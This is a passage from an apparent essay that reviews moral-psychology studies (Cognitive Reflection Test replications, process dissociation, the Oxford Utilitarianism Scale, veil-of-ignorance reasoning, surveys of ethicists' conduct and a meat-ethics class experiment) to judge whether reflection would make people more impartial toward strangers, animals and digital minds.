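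Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, used the test to prompt people to reflect. They randomly assigned participants to take it before or after judging three dilemmas. In the first, a submarine is short of oxygen, and the captain can save the rest of his crew only by shooting an injured man. In the second, a mother hiding from soldiers must smother her crying baby, or the soldiers will find and kill everyone in the cellar. The third was the footbridge case. Participants rated the killing from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

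Participants who took the test before the dilemmas gave an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.25 for those who took it afterwards. The difference of 0.43 standard deviations only just reached statistical significance. Among those who took the test first, people who solved more puzzles also gave more utilitarian answers (a correlation of 0.39), but there was almost no correlation among those who took it second. This suggests that reflecting on the puzzles carried over to the dilemmas, because if reflective people were already more utilitarian, the correlation should have appeared in both groups. However, a follow-up study by the same researchers suggested that habitually reflective people are also more utilitarian.

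Even if the effect is real, it only partly supports the claim. The average rating in the reflective group was still below 4, the midpoint of the scale. In two of the three dilemmas the victim would die anyway, so many people who believe in a rule against killing might make an exception. The researchers also excluded participants who got every puzzle wrong, reasoning that they had probably not reflected. Exclusions removed 39% of the sample, so the result may not apply to people who find the puzzles hard.

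Two teams have repeated the experiment and published average ratings that can be compared with the original.

| Experiment | People analysed | Test first | Dilemmas first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) | about 90 | 3.77 | 3.25 | +0.52 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | +0.20 |
| Fereday (2019) | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.12 |

Attie and Knobe ran their replication for a project organized by Cova, Strickland and colleagues, who reported replications of 40 studies in *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy* (2021). About 70% succeeded, but this one failed. With 298 people, it had about a 96% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Bostyn and colleagues give the result as −0.13 standard deviations, which would mean that reflection made people less utilitarian. But the averages differ by that amount in the opposite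 direction, as predicted, though chance could easily have produced the difference.

Fereday's replication came from a university methods course, and most participants already knew the original puzzles. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, judged only 49% of 176 student replications successful, so this failure alone is weak evidence against the effect. Weighted by their precision, the two replications suggest that taking the test first raises ratings by about 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.43). The original difference of 0.52 is above that range.

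Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, tried to reproduce the finding while fixing possible weaknesses in Fereday's study. Pereira recruited participants from a different website and used less familiar puzzles, most of which needed little arithmetic. One asked how many animals of each kind Moses put on the Ark; the answer is none, because the Ark was Noah's. Of 241 participants, 160 remained after exclusions. According to *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, this attempt also failed, as people who saw the puzzles first were no more utilitarian.

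This second failure is less decisive than Pereira's plan implied. Pereira planned for 142 people in total to have a 95% chance of detecting the original effect, but needed that many in each of the two groups. With about 80 people in each group, the chance was closer to 77%. Rescues also often fail. Of the 17 that Boyce and others later reported, five mostly or fully succeeded. Pereira mentions a 2014 study by Paxton and colleagues that reproduced both original findings with a different dilemma, but the statistics for its main comparison imply only 17 participants. Taking the test probably has little or no effect on moral judgements.

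Paxton, Ungar and Greene's second experiment tested whether people respond to moral arguments. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending consensual sex between adult siblings, which many people condemn even when nobody is harmed. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when participants had extra time to deliberate. A welfarist has no objection to an act that makes nobody worse off, so deliberation moved people toward the welfarist answer in this case. But people can give up a rule that seems to protect nobody much more easily than one that protects the man on the bridge.

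### Reflection or arithmetic?

Even if taking the Cognitive Reflection Test does make people more utilitarian, reflection may not be the cause. The puzzles also involve numbers, and someone who has just been doing sums may pay more attention to the number of lives at stake. Spears and colleagues therefore compared the test with the Berlin Numeracy Test, which requires careful calculation but has no tempting wrong answers. One question is how many times a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws (about 30).

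In the study, 230 students and 222 other people living in Spain each took either the reflection test or the numeracy test, then judged three dilemmas. Some participants received a hint and a second chance when they made a mistake. This feedback improved scores on both tests, but it made people more utilitarian only if they had taken the numeracy test. If utilitarian judgements come from learning to distrust a tempting first answer, feedback on the reflection test should have increased them at least as much.

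Spears and colleagues conclude that deliberation may matter more than overriding intuitions, though they allow that the numbers themselves may have influenced people. The effects were small. The choice of test, the feedback and the difference between the two samples together explained about 4% of the variation in answers. Everyone took one test or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either test made people more utilitarian than taking no test.

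In all three dilemmas, the victim would die whatever happened, and participants had to imagine that they would die too if they refused to kill. Someone could therefore give the utilitarian answer to save herself. Humans who put digital minds first would be sacrificing their own interests, so these answers are little evidence of whether people would do that.

Dilemmas about lying are another way to separate concern for welfare from distrust of first reactions. Suppose a woman's husband had a single affair, and her friend can spare her pain by keeping quiet. In 2012, Kahane and colleagues argued that keeping quiet is both the utilitarian answer and the intuitive one, so reflection might lead people to tell the truth. But in 2013, Paxton, Bruni and Greene found that people with higher reflection scores were more likely to give the utilitarian answer in both these cases and sacrificial ones.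 This is better evidence of a link between reflection and concern for welfare than sacrificial cases alone provide, though it doesn't show that the reflection came first.

### Separating two reasons for accepting harm

People's verdicts on the footbridge case depend both on how much they care about the number of lives saved and on how strongly they object to killing, so the verdicts alone can't separate the two. In 2013, the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used a method called process dissociation to estimate each tendency separately. Participants judge pairs of similar dilemmas. In one version, the harm does enough good to justify it on balance, such as torturing someone to stop a bomb from going off, and in the other it doesn't, such as torturing someone to stop him vandalizing a bus stop. Both tendencies lead people to reject torture in the bus-stop case, but they conflict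 in the bomb case.

Let *U* be the probability that the utilitarian tendency decides the answer. If it doesn't, let *D* be the probability that the deontological tendency does. If neither decides, the person accepts the harm. The probability that she rejects it is then:

- *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* when both tendencies oppose the harm;
- (1 − *U*)*D* when they conflict, because the utilitarian tendency now favours the harm.

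Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *U*. Dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*. The table applies these formulas to three imaginary cases.

| | Rejects harm when both oppose it | Rejects harm when they conflict | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person before reflection | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| The same person afterwards | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| A callous person | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

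Reflection has strengthened both of the first person's tendencies, but her answers in conflict cases are the same as before. A researcher who used only ordinary dilemmas would conclude that reflection had no effect. The callous person accepts the harm in 80% of conflict cases, so she would look like the most committed utilitarian. But her *U* is no higher than the first person's was before reflection, and she accepts more harm because her *D* is low.

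A high *U* means that a person's answers depend on whether the harm does enough good. Many deontologists would agree that this matters, so a high *U* does not make someone a utilitarian either. The first claim holds only if concern for the outcome prevails over the rule. If *D* stayed at 0.83, *U* would have to rise from 0.40 to 0.88 for the person to accept the harm in 90% of conflict cases.

Byrd and Conway (2019) used this method in *Not all who ponder count costs* to compare two kinds of reflection. Arithmetic reflection, measured with tests such as the bat-and-ball puzzle, predicted a stronger utilitarian tendency but not a stronger or weaker deontological one. Logical reflection predicted that both tendencies would be stronger. It was measured with tasks such as judging syllogisms, where people have to notice when a conclusion they believe doesn't follow. For example, sparrows are birds,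 but that doesn't follow from the facts that all birds have wings and sparrows have wings.

This makes it risky to generalise about reflection from one test. Moral reflection involves some counting, but much of it is asking what follows from a principle and whether two cases really differ. If the logical tasks are the better model of moral reflection, more reflective people may give more weight both to saving lives and to the rule against killing.

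Patil and colleagues used a wider range of measures. Their first two studies, which gave 1,236 people ordinary dilemmas, were inconclusive about whether reasoning was related to utilitarian answers. In a third, people who gave more utilitarian answers had a thicker cortex in part of the prefrontal area associated with deliberate reasoning, but its 50 participants are a small sample for a study of brain differences. The last five studies used process dissociation with 2,125 people. Some filled in questionnaires about how much they enjoyed thinking or how open they were to opposing views. Others solved reflection puzzles or syllogisms, or played games in which they could either repeat whatever choice had just been rewarded or use the game's structure to plan ahead.

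On average across these measures, better or keener reasoners had a stronger utilitarian tendency, though the link was statistically significant for only some of them. The average link with the deontological tendency was close to zero. Patil and colleagues conclude that good reasoners accept sacrifices because they care more about the benefits, not because they are less averse to harm. This is the best evidence for the first claim. It also counters the suspicion that utilitarian answers merely reflect callousness, since in other studies Patil and colleagues cite, people with callous or antisocial traits had a weaker deontological tendency but not a stronger utilitarian one.

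The finding about the deontological tendency is less certain, because results varied considerably between measures. A positive link with some kinds of reasoning, such as the one Byrd and Conway found, could exist even if the average is near zero. All of this evidence is also correlational, and education or an interest in abstract questions could make people both better at puzzles and more attentive to consequences.

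### Intelligence and the motivation to think

Idealized people would presumably be better at reasoning than ordinary people, and more willing to do it. Bostyn and colleagues tested whether reasoning ability alone makes a difference. In three studies, they gave 421 Belgian undergraduates 45 logic problems to solve in 12 minutes, and 254 North Americans a ten-word vocabulary test. Across the studies, the correlation between test scores and utilitarian answers was −0.02. In their main analysis, the absence of a link was about seven times more credible than the positive link that dual-process theory suggests.

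Bostyn and colleagues argue that intelligence could well matter in these dilemmas even though the only calculation is that five is more than one, because the hard part is weighing the benefit against the norms that the sacrifice would violate. But results varied between their three studies, a vocabulary test is a rough measure of intelligence, and university students probably differ less in ability than people in general do.

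They suggest that the links other researchers have found come from motivation. People who like to think may take longer to answer, and their emotional reaction may fade in the meantime. If so, making people more intelligent would not make them more utilitarian, but making them more patient might. It would also weaken the case that reasoning produces the change, since fading emotion would explain it instead. Patil and colleagues' results fit this explanation only in part, since some of their measures assess performance and not just willingness to think.

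### Thinking about reasons

Solving a puzzle about a bat and a ball is very different from thinking through a moral problem. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), Ng, Luke and Gawronski came closer to studying moral thinking by telling some participants to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, which varied in whether the benefits of an action outweighed its harms and whether a moral norm forbade the action or called for it.

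This variety fixes a flaw in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, where the utilitarian answer always requires acting, so someone who just prefers not to get involved looks like someone who believes in the rule against killing. With both kinds of norm, the researchers could separately estimate how far answers depended on consequences, how far they depended on norms, and whether people generally preferred to act or do nothing.

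*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), a news report, describes three experiments with final samples of 165, 249 and 503 people. In all three, people who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms than people who relied on intuition. They were also more sensitive to consequences, but only in the second experiment. Their general preference for action rose in the first experiment, fell in the second and did not change in the third.

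The third experiment also included a group who thought about their intuitions before answering. Their sensitivity to norms did not rise in the same way, and differences in response time did not consistently explain the effect in any of the experiments. So the effect seems to depend on what people think about, not just how long they think. If quick emotion were the only source of deontological judgements, looking for reasons should not have strengthened them.

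The researchers did not control which reasons people considered. Many participants may have relied on familiar rules because those are the easiest to state, or because they guessed that a respectable answer would mention them (a demand effect). Longer reflection might lead them to question the rules they started with. But the result agrees with what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found when they told academics to reflect.

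Other instructions have had the opposite effect. Spears and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Li and others in which people told to think analytically gave more utilitarian answers. An instruction to analyse may lead people to compare quantities, while an instruction to find reasons may lead them to look for principles. Idealized people would do both, and none of these experiments shows which would influence their answers more.

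### How far the first claim survives

It is plausible that people who reason more tend to pay somewhat more attention to consequences. The process-dissociation studies support this weak version of the claim, although they don't show that reasoning is the cause. The prediction depends on a stronger version, in which reflection leads people to let total welfare override the rule against harm. The evidence for that version is poor. The experiment that seemed to show such an effect has failed to replicate, and directly asking people to reflect morally has sometimes made them more committed to the rule.

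Spears and colleagues describe research by Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015) in which people with high reflection scores tended to take a middle position, regarding the sacrifice as permissible but not required. This position doesn't include a duty to maximize welfare. If reflective people took the same view of digital minds, they might allow others to give humanity's resources to those minds without feeling obliged to give their own.

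These short experiments can't rule out a larger change after years of reflection. But most philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey, who have had years to reflect, still would not push the man. Although selection and shared training complicate this comparison, it gives no reason to expect the small laboratory effects to grow with more reflection.

The prediction could be partly right even if the stronger version of the claim is false, because giving away your own resources breaks no rule against harm. Someone could reject instrumental harm at every stage of reflection and still become much more willing to make sacrifices of her own. Sacrificial dilemmas can't show whether she would, because the person harmed in them is nearly always someone other than the person deciding.

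## Does reflection make people more impartial at their own expense?

A person can approve of pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five others and still never give a stranger anything of her own. Utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality by both permitting such harm and requiring people to give to strangers. Peter Singer is admired for his arguments for giving but notorious for his views on when harm is permissible. In March 2017, disability activists angered by his support for killing some severely disabled babies stopped him from speaking by internet link to a university club in Canada. The club belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others, and Singer's writing on charity had inspired its founding.

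*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) uses this incident to introduce a two-dimensional model of utilitarian psychology. In this model, acceptance of instrumental harm and impartial beneficence are separate traits in ordinary people, so someone may have a lot of one and little of the other. If the model is right, sacrificial dilemmas are a poor test of the second of the five claims, that reflection weakens people's partiality to themselves, their kin and their species.

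To measure the two traits, the researchers collected 94 statements on which utilitarians and their opponents might disagree, and asked 11 moral philosophers, including Singer, to review them. The researchers then asked 960 Americans to rate their agreement with the remaining 77 statements from 1 to 7, and looked for statements whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. The resulting Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine items. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether you must give up a leg if that is the only way to save another person's life. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as whether torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

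Scores on the two halves were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 in this sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people. The second group also answered questions about their personality and attitudes and said how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to a charity for people in poor countries.

| Correlation with | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for people in trouble | 0.33 | −0.16 |
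| Identification with all of humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Amount of the bonus given away | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Level of education | −0.04 | −0.04 |

People with more concern for others were more impartially beneficent but less willing to accept harm. If reflection worked by dampening people's emotions, it could therefore make them more willing to sacrifice a stranger but less willing to give anything up to help one. The two traits were somewhat related, though, since people with higher impartial beneficence were also somewhat more willing to approve of killing in three sacrificial dilemmas. Even so, we can't predict from the trolley studies how reflection affects generosity.

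In the last two rows, people who enjoyed thinking were no more impartial than people who didn't, and neither were people with more education. With 282 participants, the true correlation with enjoyment of thinking could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.18, so any link is probably weak. The result for education is less informative, because 80% of the sample had been to college. One of the items is about caring equally for all human beings, and none mentions animals or machines, so a high scorer might still put her own species first.

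### Philosophers and the two traits

Kahane's team also gave the scale to 81 people working in moral philosophy, just over half of them graduate students. The 19 who described themselves as utilitarians scored higher on both halves than the others. Among these philosophers, scores on the two halves were strongly correlated (0.75).

The high correlation between the two traits may reflect how Kahane and colleagues recruited participants. They used the email lists of organizations chosen partly because some leaned toward utilitarianism and others against it. Combining committed supporters of a theory with committed opponents produces a high correlation even if most philosophers are somewhere in between. The correlation therefore does not establish that reflection leads people to see that both traits follow from a single principle. If reflection did have this effect, it would matter for the prediction,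 since people who adopted the principle would accept the first two claims together.

The correlation was also about as high among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78), and years spent in philosophy were almost unrelated to impartial beneficence (0.08). Philosophers either learned to connect the two traits early in their training or arrived with a consistent view. Seeing the connection doesn't necessarily make a philosopher more impartial, because one who realizes that the same principle requires her to give away a kidney and to torture an innocent person may accept both or reject the principle.

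### Asking people to reason about their own sacrifices

If deliberation makes people more impartial, relying on intuition should make them less so. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019) tested this in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, prompting 970 people across three experiments to rely on either intuition or deliberation before making moral judgements. Relying on intuition made people less willing to accept instrumental harm, as the dual-process theory predicts, but did not reduce their impartial beneficence.

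Jaquet and Cova (2021) studied judgements on five issues that divide utilitarians and deontologists: sacrificial dilemmas, harmless violations of moral rules, the difference between harming and failing to help, the justification of punishment, and how much people owe to those in need. For the last issue, participants read about people who declined to give up a great deal, such as most of a fortune, to help others. In five studies, Jaquet and Cova distracted participants, hurried them, or tried to make them reflect by setting them tricky puzzles or telling them to think carefully.

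A utilitarian would condemn many of these refusals. But *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024) reports that in the last three studies, people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test condemned them less. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reflection made them more forgiving. The attempts to induce reflection should provide better causal evidence, but Gouiran and Cova suspect that such methods often fail to change how much people reflect. They cite one of the five studies as a sign of this.

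The most favourable evidence for the claim comes from Simpson's University of Alberta doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2024). In ordinary dilemmas about self-sacrifice, someone who says that a driver should go over a cliff to avoid hitting five people may be counting lives, or may think that people should always put others first. To separate these motives, Simpson applied process dissociation to ten pairs of dilemmas. In one version of the cliff case, the driver would otherwise hit five people. In the other, she would hit one person older than she is, so her sacrifice would probably do more harm than good.

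Participants said whether the selfish choice was acceptable in each case. Suppose someone calls it unacceptable in 8 of the 10 cases where a sacrifice would do more good, and in 5 of the 10 where it wouldn't. Her score for self-sacrificial utilitarianism is the difference, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Altruism here means a tendency to favour self-sacrifice whether or not it does more good, and her score for it is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

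Three of the studies compared these scores with participants' results on the reflection test. In two of them, Simpson also told half the participants to rely on reason rather than emotion and the other half to do the opposite.

| Participants | Reflection test and self-sacrificial utilitarianism | Reflection test and altruism | Effect of the instruction to use reason on self-sacrificial utilitarianism |
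|---|---|---|---|
| 168 students | 0.21 | 0.01 | not tested |
| 268 online workers | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.16 standard deviations (not significant) |
| 696 students | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.28 standard deviations |

The instruction had a statistically significant effect only in the larger of the two studies, although the thesis's abstract presents it as effective in both. In the larger study, participants told to use reason scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.42 for those told to use emotion. Without a group that received no instruction, we can't know whether reason raised the score or emotion lowered it. Some participants may also have taken "reason" as a hint to compare numbers, which would be a demand effect.

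A higher score does not necessarily mean a greater willingness to make sacrifices. The score rises if someone condemns selfishness more often when a sacrifice would do more good, but also if she condemns it less often when a sacrifice would be wasteful. Only the first change supports the prediction, because digital minds are supposed to gain far more than humans lose.

The instruction to use reason seems to have produced both changes. It left the altruism score unchanged, which implies that people who received it condemned selfishness about four percentage points more often when a sacrifice would do more good and about three points less often when it wouldn't. The four-point increase is small but in the predicted direction.

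The results for the reflection test are less favourable than they look. In the two larger samples, people with higher test scores were slightly more utilitarian about self-sacrifice but also slightly less altruistic. The published averages and correlations imply that these differences almost exactly cancel out when a sacrifice would do more good, so reflective people condemned selfishness about as often as anyone else in those cases. They tolerated it more when the sacrifice would do less good. The figures suggest that they were more demanding about worthwhile sacrifices only in the smallest sample. The cancelling out may explain why Simpson found no link with the reflection test in an earlier study that did not use paired dilemmas.

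Simpson also sorted 1,418 participants into three groups according to their answers. The group with the highest reflection scores was the most utilitarian about self-sacrifice, attending to the total good it would do. A more altruistic group, with lower reflection scores, cared about others regardless of the total and was the most demanding. By a rough calculation from the group averages, the altruistic group condemned selfishness about 83% of the time when a sacrifice would do more good, compared with about 67% for the more reflective group.

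These findings can be reconciled with those of Capraro and colleagues. In Simpson's first study, people's impartial beneficence on the Oxford scale depended on both their altruism and their self-sacrificial utilitarianism, and slightly more on their altruism. If reasoning makes people more careful about which sacrifices are worth making, but no more altruistic, their Oxford scores may hardly change.

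### Reflective people may simply be more lenient

Gouiran and Cova suggest that reflective people may be slower to condemn an act without being more utilitarian, which would explain the results for both kinds of dilemma. Their explanation builds on the finding of Royzman and colleagues that reflective people tend to see the sacrifice as permissible but not required. A utilitarian would judge acts such as lying or torture obligatory when they would do more good than harm, but in data from Piazza and Sousa (2014), reflection scores had almost no correlation with how often people made that judgment.

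To test this idea, Gouiran and Cova wrote short stories about minor but clear moral violations, with no competing considerations for a subtle thinker to notice. In two further studies, with 455 and 428 participants, more reflective people judged such violations less harshly. This leniency statistically accounted for at least part of the link between reflection and utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas.

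A lenient person looks utilitarian when she won't condemn someone for pushing the man off the bridge, but looks like an opponent of utilitarianism when she won't condemn a millionaire for keeping his money. If reflective people are more lenient, the evidence could therefore seem to support the first claim and count against the second, even if reflection doesn't change how much people care about total welfare. Studies that ask people to judge others cannot rule this out, because a woman might give away half her income and still not blame her friends for keeping theirs.

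People's own giving is therefore better evidence. Researchers often study it with the public goods game. In Simpson's version, each of four players received 100 raffle tokens and could put any number into a common pool, which was doubled and divided equally. A player who contributed one token got half a token back, while the other three gained one and a half between them. In the largest study, players gave an average of 53 tokens. Those with higher scores for self-sacrificial utilitarianism gave slightly more (a correlation of 0.14), as did those with higher altruism scores (0.12). But the correlation between giving and scores on the reflection test was 0.06, which is not statistically significant.

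Other research suggests that reflection may reduce generosity. Simpson cites a meta-analysis by Rand (2016), which found that when cooperating brings no strategic benefit, people cooperate more if they rely on intuition. Gouiran and Cova cite a 2015 study by Corgnet and colleagues in which people with higher reflection scores were less likely to make very costly gifts. These games involve small sums and quick decisions, so they are weak evidence about what someone would conclude after years of thought. But they do count against the idea that a few more minutes of thought usually makes people more generous.

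### Imagining that you could be anyone

People may need a better method of reflection, not just more reflection. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested a method that philosophers and economists have long used to think about justice. People using this method choose as if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, for example in the footbridge case.

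1. Participants imagine that they have an equal chance of being any of the six people whose lives are at stake.
2. They consider their odds. They have a five-in-six chance of living if someone pushes the man, and a one-in-six chance if nobody does.
3. They say what they would want the person on the bridge to do.
4. They answer the usual question about whether pushing the man is morally acceptable.

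In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, people who first reasoned behind a veil of ignorance gave more utilitarian answers than a comparison group who answered the usual question without doing so. This happened in the footbridge case, a medical dilemma, a question about policy on self-driving cars, and a real choice between a more effective charity and a less effective one.

The experiments show that people can be led to more impartial answers by a line of reasoning that many of them accept. But the veil of ignorance imposes impartiality. Someone who doesn't know who she is can't favour herself or her family, so even a completely selfish chooser has to consider everyone. The researchers' checks support this reading, because the effect depended on impartial thinking and not merely on working with probabilities or taking another person's perspective.

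Assuming equal odds also builds in a way of adding up welfare. If a chooser has the same chance of being each person and wants the highest expected welfare for herself, she will choose whatever gives the highest average welfare, which is also the highest total when the number of people is fixed. In the thousand-to-one case, a chooser who might be any of the humans or digital minds would give humans nothing. If she disliked risk enough to value welfare by its logarithm, she would divide the resources equally, for the same mathematical reason that one of the prioritarians considered earlier would. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the veil famous, did not let the choosers assume equal odds, and argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off.

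The prediction holds only if reflective people would choose to reason behind the veil about their own lives, and the experiments do not test whether they would. A father may think that knowing which child is his matters morally. He could then follow every step of a procedure that hides this knowledge and still reject the result. Choosing between two charities also requires no sacrifice from the chooser, so people who become more impartial between strangers need not become less partial toward themselves.

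### Discussion and education

Idealized reflection might also include talking things through with others. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked groups of four or five people to judge dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would benefit more people. Participants answered privately, then discussed the cases and reached a joint answer, then answered privately again.

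The groups' joint answers were more utilitarian than the private answers members gave before and after the discussion. If good arguments had persuaded the members, their second private answers should have matched the group's decision. The researchers suggest instead that deciding together temporarily eases the stress of breaking a rule, and participants in a second experiment were less anxious during and after the discussion. As in other sacrificial dilemmas, the groups were mostly deciding what should happen to other people, so the finding has little bearing on whether discussion makes people more willing to make sacrifices themselves.

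Education over a lifetime might widen people's concern for others in ways that short experiments cannot. Economists use the term moral universalism for the extent to which people treat strangers as well as they treat members of their own groups. *Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2022) measured this by asking a representative sample of Americans to divide hypothetical sums of money between the two. Older, richer and more religious people were less universalist. Older people have had more time to reflect, so the age result does not support the idea that reflection gradually widens concern, though differences between generations could hide such an effect.

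Universalism here means treating neighbours and foreigners equally, however much or little one gives. Someone who would give nothing to either is more universalist than someone who gives a great deal to both but more to the neighbour. This distinction may help explain why religious people were less universalist in this study but slightly more impartially beneficent on the Oxford scale. Evidence that educated people draw fewer distinctions between groups would therefore not show that they would give up more of what they have. Kahane and colleagues found no relation between education and impartial beneficence on the Oxford scale, which does include questions about personal sacrifice.

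### Stricter principles, similar conduct

Professional ethicists have reflected on morality for much longer than any experiment lasts, and some of their conduct can be checked. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects at universities in five US states. The response rate was 58%, high for a survey of this kind.

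Respondents first rated how morally good or bad various actions were on a nine-point scale. They then reported their own behaviour on matters such as giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood, voting and answering students' emails. The online questionnaire had no back button, so respondents could not soften their moral ratings after describing their behaviour. The researchers could compare some of the answers, including those about voting, with what people had actually done.

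Ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, including vegetarianism and charitable giving, but they did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any issue. Schwitzgebel and Rust had set out four simple views of what philosophical reflection does, each leading to different expectations.

| View of moral reflection | Ethicists' conduct | Match between their principles and conduct |
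|---|---|---|
| It reveals moral truths, and people act on them | Better | Closer |
| It changes neither attitudes nor conduct | No different | No different |
| It supplies excuses for what people do anyway | No different or worse | Closer |
| It reveals moral truths, but people don't act on them | No different | Possibly looser |

No single view fits all the results. On charity, ethicists held stricter principles than other groups but behaved similarly, and their conduct matched their principles least. This is what one would expect if they had been persuaded but had not changed their behavior. On voting, their conduct matched their principles more closely than any other group's did. That ethicists behaved no better counts against the first view, which people who hope to improve the world by teaching ethics would like to be true.

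With groups of about 200, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller improvements. Ethicists might also have started out worse than their colleagues and improved. Only some of the questions concern impartiality. One of the others was about how often people kept in touch with their mothers, which an impartial welfarist might think less important than helping strangers.

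Still, Schwitzgebel and Rust had found much the same with other measures. Most philosophers they surveyed at a conference rated the ethicists in their own departments as behaving no better than specialists in metaphysics and epistemology. Public records showed that ethicists voted no more often than other professors, and ethics books appeared to go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. In one small exception, environmental ethicists left less rubbish in their conference rooms.

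Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on the great majority of issues. Their attitudes were less consistently strict than in the American survey, and on some issues they were more lenient than other professors. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them. So on at least one issue, stricter principles have accompanied personal sacrifice, although people who already avoided meat may have been more likely to become ethicists.

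People who believe the prediction could reply that it concerns what people would conclude, not how they would act. Someone who concludes that she should give away a tenth of her income may be too weak-willed, busy or frightened to do it, and idealized people might not have these failings. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from ethicists' behaviour that their arguments failed to persuade them. But it only removes a piece of evidence against the prediction. The remaining evidence for it is modest, because someone can think it somewhat worse to give nothing to charity without thinking that a stranger's welfare matters as much as her own child's.

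People sometimes fail to act on a principle they have endorsed because they don't believe it, not because their will is weak. An ethicist who endorses a demanding principle in a questionnaire may discover that she doesn't believe it when she has to choose between a donation and her daughter's education. Her choice would then be part of her reflection, and an idealized version of her would still make it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people whether they would support a rule that bound everyone, such as a tax to help strangers. Someone who believes the principle but lacks the resolve to follow it alone should welcome the rule, while someone who has changed her mind would vote against it.

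## What argument and education do to concern for animals

When researchers assign students to study arguments about animals, they largely avoid the selection effect that complicates the evidence on ethicists who don't eat meat. These experiments also provide evidence on whether reflection weakens people's partiality to their own species, a part of the second claim that studies of giving to strangers don't address. Animals are also the closest real precedent for digital minds, since concern for either has to extend beyond humans.

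### A class on the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, describe what they believe was the first controlled test of whether ordinary philosophy classes change how students behave outside the classroom. The study involved 1,332 students in four large introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, the researchers gave about half of the courses' existing weekly discussion groups material on eating meat and the rest material on charity.

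Students in the meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that meat production causes a great deal of suffering and that enjoying the taste does not justify it. The charity groups read an article in which Singer argues that people should give money to charities that save lives instead of spending it on luxuries. Both sets of students could also watch a video, and they discussed their reading for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant.

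Among the researchers, Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference because he had found that ethicists behave much like other professors.

About a week after the discussions, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. Because students may answer a questionnaire the way they think researchers want, the researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 students, who did not know that anyone would examine them. They focused on purchases of $4.99 or more to exclude most small snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 51.6% before the discussions to 45.3% after in the meat groups, but barely changed in the charity groups, from 51.6% to 51.9%.

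The fall in meat purchases lasted at least several weeks and came from many students buying a little less. Only one student clearly stopped buying meat.

The experiment had some weaknesses. Students joined their groups almost at random in the spring courses, but more haphazardly in the autumn ones. The teaching assistants knew the hypotheses and chose their own topics, and everyone who taught the meat material was a vegetarian. The researchers chose the $4.99 cutoff before they received any receipts, but they could not publicly register their analysis beforehand because they did not know what the data would look like.

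They had planned to rely on $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but these showed no effect. Of the 373 students who used one, 10% in each group bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. This does not contradict the receipts. If the class had reduced the odds of buying meat by the same proportion as in the receipts, the share of vouchers spent on meat would have fallen only from 90% to about 87.5%, too small a change to detect with fewer than 200 people in each group. But the vouchers show that students who had a full meal nearly always chose meat. Many of the meatless purchases in the receipts were drinks and snacks, so some students may have replaced a meat meal with snacks rather than a vegetarian meal.

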